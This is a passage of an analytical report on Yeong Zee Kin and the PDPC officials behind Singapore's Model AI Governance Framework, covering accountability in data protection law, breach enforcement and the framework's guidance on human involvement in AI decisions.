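# Yeong Zee Kin and the PDPC leadership behind Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework

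## The officials, the commission and the record they left

Yeong Zee Kin is a lawyer and former regulator whom official biographies credit with leading the work on Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that deploy artificial intelligence. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's data protection regulator, published the first edition in January 2019 and the second in January 2020, when Yeong was its Deputy Commissioner. Tan Kiat How, the Commissioner, and Leong Keng Thai, who chaired the commission's statutory advisory committee, spoke for it on the subject in those years. Their speeches and the commission's own papers are the main evidence of how the framework's makers understood their work.

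### A regulator inside a development agency

The PDPC administers and enforces the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), which governs how private organisations collect, use and disclose information about identifiable people. Section 3 of the Act recognises both individuals' right to protect their data and organisations' need to use it for reasonable purposes (Singapore Statutes Online, *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, 2012). The Act's data protection duties do not apply to public agencies, which follow separate rules. Yeong told OpenGov Asia (2017) that those rules are closely based on the same principles.

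The main duties took effect only in July 2014, and the commission published its first enforcement decisions in April 2016. Yeong called the commission "a new and small department" in the 2017 interview, the year before it took up AI.

In October 2016 the government turned its Infocomm Development Authority into the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and brought the PDPC inside the new agency. Section 5 of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, in Lawplayer's copy, designates IMDA as the commission. Legally, then, the PDPC is IMDA acting under another name, though it has its own Commissioner and deputies.

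Besides its data protection role, IMDA regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital industries. In its fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), IMDA said its tasks included driving the adoption of AI by industry and reviewing regulations "for a conducive AI business environment". The guidance on the responsible use of AI therefore came from an agency whose mission included getting more companies to use it. Slides from Privacy Laws & Business, a publisher on data protection law, class the PDPC as "a government authority, not an independent DPA" (data protection authority). The same slides record that the PDPC still imposed large fines in 2019, of S$250,000 on SingHealth, a public healthcare group, and S$750,000 on IHIS, its technology provider, over a breach that affected 1.5 million people.

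### Who held which office

Tan was Commissioner from January 2017 to June 2020 and, for the period relevant here, also chief executive of IMDA (PDPC's *New Commissioner for Personal Data Protection Commission* (2020)). Yeong worked under Tan at both bodies concurrently, as Deputy Commissioner at the PDPC and as the Assistant Chief Executive of IMDA in charge of its Data Innovation and Protection Group. Yeong's two titles appear to have been one job, since the Singapore Government Directory's *Data Innovation and Protection Group* entry gives the PDPC's contact details and mission statement.

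Yeong told OpenGov Asia that the deputy's duties included the timeliness of investigations and the quality of decisions. The deputy also handled policy, making sure that guidelines and amendments to the Act kept up with technology and supported national programmes such as the Digital Economy and Smart Nation, so AI guidance fell naturally within the role.

The official biographies do not say when Yeong took up either post. PDPC's *Annual Report 2015/16* lists him as the commission's own Assistant Chief Executive, at a time when it had a chairman and members but no Commissioner. He gave the opening keynote at a privacy conference in 2016 as the PDPC's representative, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2016). By Privacy Awareness Week in the spring of 2017 he was Deputy Commissioner. He cannot have held the IMDA title before October 2016, when IMDA was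 formed. Yeong had therefore been in the commission's senior leadership for about two years, and Deputy Commissioner for at least one, when its first paper on AI appeared.

Yeong, a technology lawyer, began his career in the Attorney-General's Chambers, the government's legal office, and was later a partner at the law firm Rajah & Tann and chief information officer of the Supreme Court (Singapore Academy of Law, 2023). Immediately before joining IMDA, he was Director of Technology Law in the Chambers' Civil Division and legal adviser to the Smart Nation Programme Office and the Cyber Security Agency.

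Leong Keng Thai, the veteran of the three, had chaired the PDPC before the 2016 reorganisation while serving as deputy chief executive of IMDA's predecessor. By January 2019 he was Executive Chairman of the Data Protection Advisory Committee (DPAC), a panel under the PDPA that advises the commission on policy and important enforcement questions. Five new members from various sectors joined eleven existing ones in February 2019, according to PDPC's *New DPAC Members Appointed in 2019* (2019). The 2021–22 committee listed in PDPC's *Profiles of Advisory Committee Members* included a healthcare union president, Mastercard's privacy counsel and the dean of a law school. DPAC dealt with data protection in general, and the government set up a separate council for AI.

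### From a discussion paper to two editions

The Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which former Attorney-General V.K. Rajah was to chair, was one of three initiatives that IMDA announced on 5 June 2018. The other two were a discussion paper that the PDPC released to frame the council's deliberations and a five-year research programme on the governance of AI and data use that Singapore Management University (SMU) was to run.

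The PDPC offered what it called a "preliminary analysis" in its *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018). It proposed that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric. It also sketched a four-stage framework for applying these principles, and hoped that companies and trade associations would write their own voluntary codes.

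Seven weeks later, Tan (2018) explained the roles of the council, the discussion paper and SMU's centre in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*. The council would bring together technology providers, businesses that use AI and consumer representatives, act as a "barometer of business needs and ground sentiments", and produce model frameworks and voluntary industry codes. The discussion paper gave these parties a structured basis for debate, and the PDPC would work with the council to turn it into a model framework "in the coming months". SMU's centre had the longer-term task of building legal and policy knowledge and a pool of experts who could advise on it.

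The minister named the council's eleven members on 30 August 2018 (IMDA, 2018). In September, SMU opened its Centre for AI and Data Governance with a $4.5 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation (SMU, 2018). The council first met on 30 November (ACN Newswire, 2018), by which time a draft of the model framework existed. The press release on that meeting, which survives in Scoop's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Council on AI and Data*, records "many suggestions" for improving the draft and a call for broader consultation.

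On 15 January 2019, less than seven weeks after that first meeting, Leong Keng Thai told an audience at Peking University that the PDPC had turned the discussion paper into a model framework and planned to publish it "very soon" (*Keynote Speech by DPAC Executive Chairman, Mr Leong Keng Thai*, 2019). The first edition came out later that month. These dates make it unlikely that the council designed the framework. It commented on a text the commission had already drafted, and any wide consultation must have been either very quick or left for the second edition a year later.

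Between the two editions, Yeong presented slides to the ASEAN Law Association (2019) that listed a roundtable of sector regulators and public agencies alongside the three initiatives of 2018. The roundtable's purpose was to agree common principles across sectors, with co-ordinated sectoral regulation "where necessary".

### Recognition abroad and later careers

The first edition won a prize in 2019 from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a United Nations process led by the International Telecommunication Union. That year Yeong also sat on AIGO, the expert group that developed the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the G20 countries then endorsed. Both facts come from a biography hosted by the Singapore Academy of Law (2025) but written while Yeong was still at IMDA. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Yeong Zee Kin* adds that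 he was an observer at the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI.

The prize went to the framework itself, so it is evidence of how the document was received. The OECD seat gave Yeong access to people writing the best-known international principles in the same months that Singapore published its own. They probably exchanged some ideas, but neither biography describes what Yeong contributed to the group or learned from it.

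Yeong left for the Singapore Academy of Law, a development agency for the legal profession, and became its chief executive on 1 April 2023. He still held the post in July 2026, when IAPP's *Closing General Session* (2026) listed him as a speaker at its Asia Forum. He has continued to write on AI and data protection.

Lew Chuen Hong succeeded Tan in June 2020 as both PDPC Commissioner and chief executive of IMDA. Denise Wong became Deputy Commissioner on 1 July 2023 and Commissioner on 1 April 2026 (PDPC, *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission*, 2026). She has also remained IMDA's Assistant Chief Executive for data innovation and protection, so she now holds both Tan's former post at the commission and Yeong's former post at the agency. The post of IMDA chief executive is now separate, and Ng Cher Pong has held it since November 2025. *Singapore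 launches AI training data guidelines, expands PETs resources* (White, 2026) reports that Wong spoke as Commissioner in July 2026, at the same forum as Yeong, when the PDPC released guidelines on personal data in generative AI.

### Whose framework was it?

The claim that Yeong "spearheaded" the framework comes from his official biographies, but there are reasons not to rely on that word. Biographies of this kind give credit generously. The one written during Yeong's time at IMDA also says he oversaw the development of the 2012 PDPA, although his career before IMDA was in the courts, private practice and the Attorney-General's Chambers. Perhaps the writer meant the Act's later development. The PDPC's notice of Tan's departure says that Tan "guided" the framework's development. Leong told an audience in Beijing that, "spearheading" the national discussion, "we developed" the framework, using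 the same verb as Yeong's biographers but with "we" as its subject.

These accounts are compatible, since a chief can guide a project that a deputy leads and an institution carries out. They describe rank and responsibility but don't establish who had the ideas or wrote the text.

The discussion paper has no named author either. Its acknowledgements list thirteen government and government-linked bodies that gave feedback, among them the Attorney-General's Chambers, the Ministry of Health and an inter-agency project team on the ethics and governance of AI. They also list companies and industry groups, including Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon Web Services. IMDA described the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, as "an early and active collaborator" in creating the paper. With so many contributors, any idea in the paper could have come from outside the PDPC.

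The officials reused text across speeches, so a speech may not show what its speaker in particular thought. Tan (2019), in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, defined accountability on 15 July 2019 as taking responsibility for the personal data one holds and answering for it to those who provided it. He then discussed the idea from the perspectives of the organisation, the regulatory system and the wider world. Less than six months later Yeong (2020), in *Keynote Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin*, gave an audience in Zhuhai, China, the same definition and the same three perspectives. Yeong's speech also repeats, with light edits, two long paragraphs on how the PDPC treats companies that admit to a data breach. Tan worried, for example, that statements to customers might "exacerbate" an investigation, and Yeong's version has "compromise" instead. Leong's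 keynote at Tsinghua University (2019) also repeats whole passages, including the account of the framework, from the one he had given at Peking University two days earlier.

The shared passages do not establish that Yeong borrowed from Tan. Yeong may have drafted them for the Commissioner to deliver, or a speechwriter may have served both. An earlier speech slightly suggests that Yeong already used some of this language. *Keynote Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin* (Yeong, 2019), delivered in May, before Tan's speech, opened with a line about an "increasingly connected and competitive" business environment that reappears almost unchanged in Zhuhai. One stock phrase is thin evidence, however, and the theme of moving from compliance to accountability is older than any of these speeches. The PDPC's 2020 notice credits Tan with leading that move, but "From Compliance to Accountability"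 was already a heading in the chairman's message of the 2015/16 annual report, when Leong was chair.

A speech by any of the three is therefore good evidence of the PDPC's position but does little to show that the speaker came up with the ideas in it. Passages that appear in only one man's speech are better evidence of personal emphasis. For example, Tan's speech has no counterpart to Yeong's remarks in Zhuhai on building data protection without treating privacy as a fundamental right, though the audience may explain the difference.

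A first-hand account of the drafting would settle the matter, but none has come to light. The nearest thing is an interview that Yeong gave to Asian Legal Business after moving to the Academy. He said his responsibilities in government had included "developing governance for responsible AI", but he did not describe how the framework was written or who wrote it.

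## What the commission meant by accountability

The PDPC's idea of accountability came from its work on data protection, and it later carried the idea into its AI guidance. Its leaders used the word to mean more than obeying the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA). Under what they called the compliance approach, a company treats the PDPA as a list of requirements, meets them and does nothing more. An accountable company also works out where its own use of data could hurt people, deals with those risks before anything goes wrong, and can show others what it did. Yeong argued for accountability in Zhuhai in January 2020, pointing out that data incidents happen even to companies that comply with the law, and that no later remedy reverses the harm to customers.

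Yeong's wording changed over the years. In a speech in Hong Kong in September 2017, he called accountability an organisation's promise to customers to handle their data "respectfully and carefully", and said the organisation must be able to back up that promise by demonstrating its precautions (Yeong, 2017, *Keynote Speech by Mr Yeong Zee Kin, Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*). By the Zhuhai speech, he was using the definition he shared with Tan, based on responsibility and answerability.

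A company chooses whether to make a promise, but it is responsible for data because it holds it. The later wording also covered more people, since Yeong had explained in May 2019 that companies must answer to employees and business partners as well as customers. The 2017 definition included being able to show what precautions a company had taken, but in 2020 Yeong mentioned this only after the definition, as a way to reassure partners and customers. Neither version covers what happens when a company's answer is unsatisfactory, which depends on the PDPA and the commission's enforcement.

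### A shift of emphasis

Yeong told the same audience in May 2019 that the move from compliance to accountability changed the emphasis but not the principle. Section 11 of the PDPA already made an organisation responsible for personal data in its possession or under its control, and required it to designate someone to ensure that it complied. Yeong traced the principle to a voluntary 2003 Model Data Protection Code for the private sector.

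The text of the Act supports this claim, though the label "accountability" is newer. The PDPC called the duties in sections 11 and 12 the "Openness Obligation" until July 2019, when Tan renamed them the "Accountability Obligation". Iswaran (2020), in *Opening Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading*, told Parliament that the two sections only implied the principle and that the government's amending bill would make it explicit.

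Yeong's plan had three stages: guides and tools from 2017, then a certificate for companies with good practices, then amendments to the Act. The amendments would let companies use personal data without express consent in more situations, with risk assessments as a safeguard. Companies had long been responsible for the data they held, but using that responsibility as a partial substitute for asking for consent was new.

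### The argument about consent

The PDPA relied on consent. Unless an exception applied, a company had to tell people what it wanted their data for and get their agreement. At Peking University in January 2019, Leong explained step by step why consent was no longer enough.

When the Act was new, people supplied most personal data themselves, but a networked sensor records anyone who comes within range. The company has no obvious moment to tell people why it is collecting their data, and they do nothing that clearly signals agreement. Yeong made the same point in GovInsider's *Inside Singapore's vision for data and privacy*, adding that sensors in public places often have no user interface for requesting consent.

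Old data raises a different problem, because a company that obtained consent for a fixed list of purposes could not have asked about uses nobody had thought of yet. Leong thought it was often unworkable to contact every customer again, and "economically wasteful" to leave the data unused.

A company can try to avoid both problems by asking in advance for consent to almost anything. Yeong said in Hong Kong that the PDPC had found such clauses in its investigations, and that in one published decision it had refused to accept one as a company's defence. A clause that broad doesn't tell customers what they are agreeing to, and after that decision a company couldn't safely rely on it either. Yeong concluded that the law should discourage broad advance consent and provide "parallel bases" for using data.

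Leong described two of these options. A company could notify customers of a new use, give them time to opt out, and then treat those who did not as having consented. It could also proceed without consent where society had a larger interest in the use. Leong gave the example of monitoring payments for fraud and money laundering, since the customers who object to such checks are often the "crooks" themselves. In Yeong's view, compulsory risk assessments made it possible to offer these options.

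The fraud example is persuasive because the people most likely to refuse are those everyone else needs protection from. It does little to justify re-using data for new products, where a customer who refuses harms nobody and the main reason for not asking is cost. The opt-out doesn't solve the sensor problem, since a company that cannot ask a passer-by for consent usually cannot send them a notice either. A middle course, which Yeong called dynamic consent, was to ask through a pop-up just before the new use or to give people a dashboard of choices. It suits apps better than street sensors, and Yeong recommended it only for cases where "consent has to be obtained".

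### What the 2020 amendments enacted

The amendments, which Parliament debated on 2 November 2020, turned both grounds into law. To rely on "deemed consent by notification", a company must first assess the risks and conclude that the new use is unlikely to adversely affect the individual. It must then notify customers and give them a reasonable period to opt out. Customers can still withdraw consent later. Iswaran gave the example of a bank that wants to use customers' voice data to verify their identity. To rely on the "legitimate interests" exception, a company must reduce the risks where it can, conclude that the overall benefit outweighs any remaining harm to the individual, and disclose that it is using the exception.

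One of the new grounds, the "business improvement" exception, does not require a risk assessment. It lets companies use personal data to develop products, run more efficiently and get to know their customers, provided that a reasonable person would consider the purpose appropriate and the company cannot achieve it without the personal data. In *Closing Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading* (2020), Iswaran defended this exception and the one for research as "tightly scoped". The bargain Yeong had described, in which a company assesses risk in return for more freedom to use data, therefore covers only part of what Parliament passed.

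Companies also took on a duty to notify the PDPC of breaches of significant scale, which Iswaran said would mean those affecting 500 people or more. When significant harm is likely, they must notify both the PDPC and the affected individuals. In October 2022, the maximum fine rose to 10% of annual turnover in Singapore or S$1 million, whichever is higher.

### From guides to certification

The first tools were guides. A data protection management programme sets out what senior managers must decide, which policies the company follows and who carries them out. An impact assessment is narrower. A company might do one before sharing data in a new way, to measure the risks and plan how to reduce them. The PDPC added a free online tool for finding gaps in a company's practices. It also worked with the central bank and the Singapore Institute of Directors to put data protection into a guide for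 board risk committees, so that directors would treat it as a business risk.

The Data Protection Trustmark followed in January 2019, after a pilot in 2018. Independent assessors examine a company's policies and practices as a whole, and the certificate lasts three years. The PDPC expected customers to reward certified companies, and Leong cited surveys in which two in three consumers said they would rather buy from one. Tan cited TRS Forensics, a risk consultancy that won a contract with a European multinational and believed the Trustmark had helped. But the surveys did not measure actual purchases, and the company's belief is weak evidence of why it won. Iswaran told Parliament that 37 organisations held the certificate by November 2020. The PDPC says the Trustmark has since become part of the national Singapore Standards.

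### One data breach, two routes

On 22 May 2019 Yeong announced two enforcement policies meant to reward accountable companies after a breach. PDPC's *Guide on Active Enforcement* (2022) contains a worked example, "Company GHI", in which an intruder gets into the company's server and probably sees customers' names and email addresses. The company admits that a shared administrator account may have been the cause.

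GHI asks to give a voluntary undertaking, which is a written commitment to fix the problem in place of a full investigation. It must ask early, show that it already had accountable policies and practices, and have a remediation plan ready that lists likely causes, proposed steps and completion dates, as the PDPC gives no extra time to write one. GHI has the Trustmark and plans to introduce two-factor authentication, stop the sharing of login details and improve its intrusion alerts, so the PDPC would probably accept. The company gains time to fix the problem and avoids a finding that it broke the law, since an undertaking is not an admission of breach. In return, the PDPC publishes the undertaking, can demand progress reports, and can open a full investigation if the company doesn't do what it promised.

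If GHI instead requests an expedited decision, it must admit liability at the outset and identify the sections of the Act it breached. It hands over its account of the incident, the evidence, any investigation reports and the names of the employees involved and their supervisors. It also agrees in writing to comply with any orders the PDPC makes. The PDPC then finds the company in breach and may fine it, but counts the early admission in its favour unless the company is a repeat offender. In one such case, the PDPC fined an online language school S$74,000 (Drew Network Asia, *Personal Data Protection Commission imposes S$74,000 fine on PPLingo Pte Ltd*).

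An undertaking or an expedited decision should take up to five or six months, compared with up to 18 for a full investigation, according to Mondaq's *Recent Updates To The Personal Data Protection Act Investigation And Enforcement Regime*. A company must have prepared before the breach to give an undertaking, but for an expedited decision it mainly has to be candid afterwards, which a badly run company can also do.

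### Individual control

Speaking for the opposition Workers' Party in the 2020 debate, Chua (*PDPA Amendment Bill*, 2020) objected that deemed consent by notification took power away from individuals, because the company that wants the data decides whether the new use will have an adverse effect on them and may not decide in their favour. Chua asked whether targeted advertising to a compulsive shopper would count as an adverse effect, and proposed that some categories of data should always need express consent.

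Iswaran replied that consumers were "not powerless", since they could take their business elsewhere, refuse consent or withdraw it. The PDPC could also ask for a company's risk assessment and review it. He said adverse effect generally meant physical harm, harassment, or serious alarm or distress. This list is narrow, and Chua's shopper may well fall outside it. The freedom to withdraw consent also does little for someone who never noticed the message.

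Companies make a similar judgement when they decide whom to tell about a breach. After a ransomware attack in 2022, the retailer Courts notified affected employees but not 941,513 customers, because it judged the customers unlikely to suffer significant harm. Lee (2026), in *Courts fined $178,000 for massive data leak*, reports that the customer data included names, identification numbers and addresses.

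Since 20 July 2026, the PDPC has required companies that train generative AI models on personal data to tell people so specifically. Previously, a broad notice about "new product development" was enough. Yeong had complained about similarly broad clauses in 2017. Lee (2026) reports in *AI-specific notifications mandatory for firms using personal data to train AI models* that companies may not refuse service to people who say no, but need not provide an opt-out channel.

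### Large firms and small ones

The 105 entries to February 2026 in PDPC's *Undertakings* include a yoga studio, a hospice, small law practices and a coffee company. The earliest undertakings went mainly to big firms, with Grab's car-hire company and HSBC among the first three in 2020. The later variety weakens the objection that undertakings may favour big firms because a company with a compliance department is more likely to have a remediation plan ready on the day of a breach. It doesn't settle the matter, because the list omits companies that asked and were turned down, or never asked. The government responded to worries about cost with free software, a starter kit and a cheap way for small firms to outsource the work of a data protection officer.

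The PDPC has fined large organisations despite their resources. The casino resort Marina Bay Sands was fined S$315,000 in October 2025, at that point the second-highest penalty under the Act, according to Lim, Alfred and Chen in *Personal Data Protection Commission clarifies Personal Data Protection Act penalty framework*. In November 2026 the PDPC announced a S$247,000 fine for Rajah & Tann, Yeong's former law firm, over a breach in 2023. Hamzah (2026) reports in *Top law firm Rajah & Tann fined S$247,000 for data breach* that the monitoring the firm paid for had worked, but its cybersecurity manager dismissed the outside vendor's repeated warnings.

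### The regulator's discretion

Yeong said openly that accepting an undertaking was "a matter for the Commission's discretion". He told The Edge Singapore that the PDPC had taken a gradual approach because "we don't want to shock the system". The stated test is whether an undertaking would achieve a similar or better outcome than a full investigation. Outsiders can hardly check this, because there is no full investigation to compare it with.

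Iswaran replied that the PDPC would publish its reasons for accepting undertakings, that the Act lists the factors for setting fines, and that companies could appeal against decisions to a panel and then to the courts. The published reasons vary in depth. PDPC's *New Commission's Decision and Undertakings on 3 July 2025* (2025) covers two undertakings in one sentence, which states that the commission had considered the number of people, the types of data and the impact. PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd* gives more detail. The company had trained the employee who sent an email to the wrong address, but the commission still faulted it for having no process for checking addresses or protecting attachments with passwords. The right of appeal mainly helps companies and does less for a customer who thinks an undertaking was too lenient.

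PDPC's *Singapore's Data Breach Landscape 2023/24* (2025) reports a 200% increase in enforcement actions and a 41% increase in large breaches, but doesn't give the underlying numbers. It counts undertakings as enforcement actions, and the commission's own list shows that these rose from 10 in 2023 to 44 in 2024, then fell to 24 in 2025. Much of the reported increase in enforcement may therefore have come from undertakings, which are a gentler form of it.

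Full cases can take far longer than the guide's estimate. The Courts decision is dated August 2026, almost four years after the attack. The case involved the retailer's third breach of its data protection duties since January 2019, following fines of S$15,000 and S$9,000, and the PDPC said a higher penalty was now necessary for deterrence. It also shows that a company assessing its own risks can get them wrong, since Courts had left its recovery servers out of regular security scans because it did not consider them critical.

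A wave of breaches in the autumn of 2026 gave a mixed picture of what had changed. Tham (2026), in *Why data breaches are surging in Singapore*, called the notices that companies sent to victims "check-the-box" and "compliance-driven". Yeong had used almost the same words for the approach he wanted to replace. But the PDPC was encouraged that more companies were notifying customers voluntarily, according to AsiaOne's *Recent cyber incidents a result of opportunistic attacks exploiting common vulnerabilities* (2026). The number of breaches cannot show what had changed, because it depends on attackers as well as on how well companies prepare. The PDPC's own preliminary account, that the attackers exploited common vulnerabilities, is more awkward for the commission because a management programme should catch such vulnerabilities.

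### A link between legal systems

Yeong also made an international case for accountability. Countries disagree about whether data protection is a fundamental right, and Singapore's courts have not read such a right into the constitution. In Zhuhai, Yeong argued that countries could work together despite this disagreement if they looked at what companies do with data, "without dogmatic insistence on value-based doctrines such as fundamental or human rights".

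The PDPA lets a company send personal data abroad if the recipient will protect it to a comparable standard. The recipient can show this through a contract, through binding rules within a corporate group, or through a certificate such as the Cross Border Privacy Rules of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Each commits the recipient to certain practices, so the two governments need not agree on why personal data deserves protection. Leong told the Peking University audience that accountability had begun as a rule for such transfers.

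There has been some progress across that divide. The PDPC says Denise Wong's international work helped strengthen ASEAN's partnership with the European Commission on model contract clauses for data transfers. Because the European Union treats data protection as a fundamental right, this partnership is a better test than an agreement among the "like-minded" jurisdictions Yeong mostly had in mind.

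But contracts between companies do not determine what governments may do with data, and a fundamental right normally binds the state as well. Giam (2020), in *PDPA Amendment Bill*, another Workers' Party speech in the 2020 debate, criticised the Act's exemption for public agencies, arguing that citizens harmed by an agency's data breach had little recourse to civil remedies and that this could look like "a lower threshold of accountability" for the government. He warned against the PDPA becoming known as "GDPR-minus", a weaker version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The government answered that it kept the principles of the two regimes aligned. The amendments brought private contractors working for public agencies under the PDPA, but not the agencies themselves.

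## How accountability was turned into a framework for AI

In December 2019, about seven weeks before the second edition of the Model Framework came out, Yeong told a conference on AI and commercial law at Singapore Management University that the framework was based on accountability and would help companies turn ethical principles into practices. The framework extended the commission's idea of accountability from the care of personal data to decisions made with AI, and Yeong said it applied to all types of data, personal or not.

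The first edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) kept the 2018 discussion paper's two principles, that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric. "Human-centric" meant putting people's interests, including their well-being and safety, first in design and use. The commission conceded that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, and told companies to pursue the aims behind them. In the second edition (2020), it added "as far as possible" and otherwise left the principles almost unchanged.

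Yeong organised the practical advice into four areas, and used the example of a travel insurer to explain one of them, human involvement. He said that automatically approving an application for cover is "probably harmless", but that full automation "may be unsuitable" for assessing a claim from a customer injured on holiday. Both editions mention the applications as a low-risk use, but the injured claimant appears only in his speech. An insurer would also have to treat the two decisions differently in the other three areas.

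### Internal governance

Yeong started with management because he wanted companies to realise how many decisions they make when they deploy AI, from product design to the choice of training data. Each decision needs the right owner inside the company. The PDPC advised companies to assign responsibility for every stage, train the staff involved, report problems to the appropriate level of management and pass on knowledge when key people leave. Companies could use their existing risk management for this.

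Mastercard, an example in the second edition, gives each proposed use of AI an initial risk score. High-risk projects go to a council that includes the chief data, privacy and information security officers, while low-risk ones go straight to development. An insurer that worked this way might leave the application system to its sales department. It would send the claims system to the senior council and choose an owner for it who understood injuries and policy terms.

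### The level of human involvement

The framework has three levels of human involvement:

- **Human in the loop:** the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor may use AI to suggest diagnoses but makes the final one.
- **Human over the loop:** a person supervises and can take control or adjust the system when something unexpected happens. The PDPC's example is a driver who changes a satellite navigation route because of congestion.
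- **Human out of the loop:** the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them, as when an online shop recommends products automatically.

To choose a level, a company places the decision on a matrix by rating both the probability and the severity of harm as low or high. In the PDPC's worked example, an online shop recommends food to its customers. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop whether mistakes are common or rare.

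The commission did not work through a high-severity case or say which level suits harm that is severe but unlikely. The result also depends on how a company defines harm. The shop counted as harm only recommendations that failed to meet customers' perceived needs. In the first edition, the PDPC added that if the system kept promoting sugary drinks to certain people, the shop should adjust it because of concern about diabetes. Such a recommendation may suit a customer's tastes and still be harmful. The second edition omits this example.

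The framework adds other factors, including whether a harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. The ride-hailing company Grab kept people out of the loop for trip allocations because it makes more than 5,000 a minute and judged that a poor one seldom endangers anyone. The second reason is better because a decision can be too fast for human review and still be dangerous. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC advised that a person should be able to take control or, failing that, shut the system down safely.

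Applicants turned down by the travel insurer can usually buy cover elsewhere before leaving, but an injured traveller whose claim is refused may already have a hospital bill and can't buy another policy to cover it. The potential harm is severe even if the system rarely makes mistakes, which suggests that a human assessor should decide each claim with the AI's advice. However, Yeong spoke only of *approving* applications. A system that automatically refused older or chronically ill applicants might do more harm than his example suggests.

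### Operations management

The third area covers the data used to train a model and the testing and monitoring that follow. Yeong included it because a company may later have to explain how an AI feature should behave, what influences it and why it made a particular decision.

The PDPC advised companies to trace the origin of their data, check its accuracy and look for groups it leaves out. It also advised them to test a model on data not used to train it and, where applicable, compare the results across demographic groups. The recruitment technology company pymetrics uses a "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice. If its model selects 50 out of 100 qualified men, it must select at least 40 out of 100 qualified women.

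When a company can't explain a model, it can at least document that the model gives consistent results in the same circumstances. The PDPC warned that this is not equivalent to an explanation. A model can also be consistently unfair. The second edition adds more demanding measures, such as having an independent team reproduce the results, but recommends them only where the risk justifies the cost.

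The insurer's claims model would probably learn from medical reports and assessors' past decisions. If the assessors had been too strict about some kinds of injury, the model could learn the same strictness, and testing how often it agreed with them would not reveal the problem.

### Communication with stakeholders

Yeong wanted customers to know when a feature used AI, have some control over it, and be able to question or contest its decisions, which he saw as a way to build trust. The PDPC matched the amount of information to how much the feature affected the customer. A general notice may be enough for a minor feature, but someone affected by a decision may need reasons and a way to challenge it. The commission thought a plain comparison could be more useful than a technical account. For example, a bank could tell a borrower that it would have approved the loan if their average debt had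 been 15% lower.

For an application, the travel insurer might simply say on its website that it uses AI. If it refuses the injured traveller's claim, it should say which evidence or policy term led to the refusal, and offer a way to correct errors and ask for a review. But the PDPC accepted that companies may withhold details of fraud detection, because criminals could use them to avoid being caught. Insurers check claims for fraud, so an honest claimant whom the system wrongly flagged might get the least explanation.

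### Demonstrating good practice

An accountable company must be able to show what it did. A provenance record shows where data came from and how the company changed it, which helps trace errors. The record does not show that the data was fair or suitable, and the PDPC acknowledged that the origin of third-party data may be hard to determine.

An audit log records how the company trained the model and what the model decided. The travel insurer's log could show what the AI recommended and whether the assessor agreed, but not whether the assessor had thought about the recommendation. Customers may never see such records. The PDPC expected a full audit of an algorithm only when a regulator needed one for an investigation.

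The Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), which IMDA and the PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum, turns the framework into questions. As set out in PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework*, the guide opens with a section on why the company is deploying AI, then follows the framework's four areas. The questions can reveal gaps, such as a model that nobody is responsible for. But the company assesses itself, so a good result shows only that it believes it follows the advice.

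PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) also announced a compendium of use cases from local and international organisations. Published cases show that businesses can apply the measures, but they are weaker evidence that the measures work, because companies have reason to present themselves well. The second edition illustrates its advice with examples from eight companies, none of which reports a failure, and the PDPC thanks all eight for their feedback on the framework.

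AI Verify came in 2022. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes it as a testing framework and toolkit for assessing AI systems against internationally recognised principles. Tests can provide evidence about the system as well as the company's procedures, but only for the properties and data the tester chooses.

A company that tests its own AI is still vouching for itself. In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five outside testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific skills, and IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said it did not mean a firm could test every type of AI system. Because accreditation applies to the testing firm, a company can't cite it as proof that its own AI is safe.

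### Accountability without a legal duty

In data protection, accountability rests on duties in the PDPA that the PDPC can enforce with fines. The Model Framework creates no such duty, and Yeong told his audience that following it was "not mandatory".

The commission softened its wording between the editions. In 2019 it said that companies "should" set up channels for feedback and for reviewing decisions, but in 2020 it "encouraged" them to. It also said in 2019 that companies "should" ensure that a person could take control of a safety-critical system, but in 2020 it said that this "would be prudent".

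The PDPA still applies when an AI system uses personal data, and the PDPC said adopting the framework would help a company demonstrate accountable data practices. Yeong also hoped such frameworks would help establish "what a reasonable standard of conduct looks like".

Harmful decisions that involve no misuse of data are harder to address. The PDPC could fine the travel insurer for leaking the injured customer's medical report, but if the insurer's model wrongly rejected the claim, the framework would give the customer no right to an explanation or a review. The customer would have to rely on the insurance contract or on financial regulation. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority now expects financial institutions to be accountable for the AI in their services, including AI from outside suppliers.

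A company can adopt accountability practices, such as assigning responsibility and keeping records, without a law requiring it to. A voluntary framework is less effective at making the company answer to the people affected, because the company can choose not to.

### The Working Group's criticisms

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI brought together researchers, data scientists and members of DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG. In June 2019 it sent the PDPC its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), which commented in detail on the framework's first edition. The group supported the project but wanted the commission to be more specific and to cover more kinds of AI.

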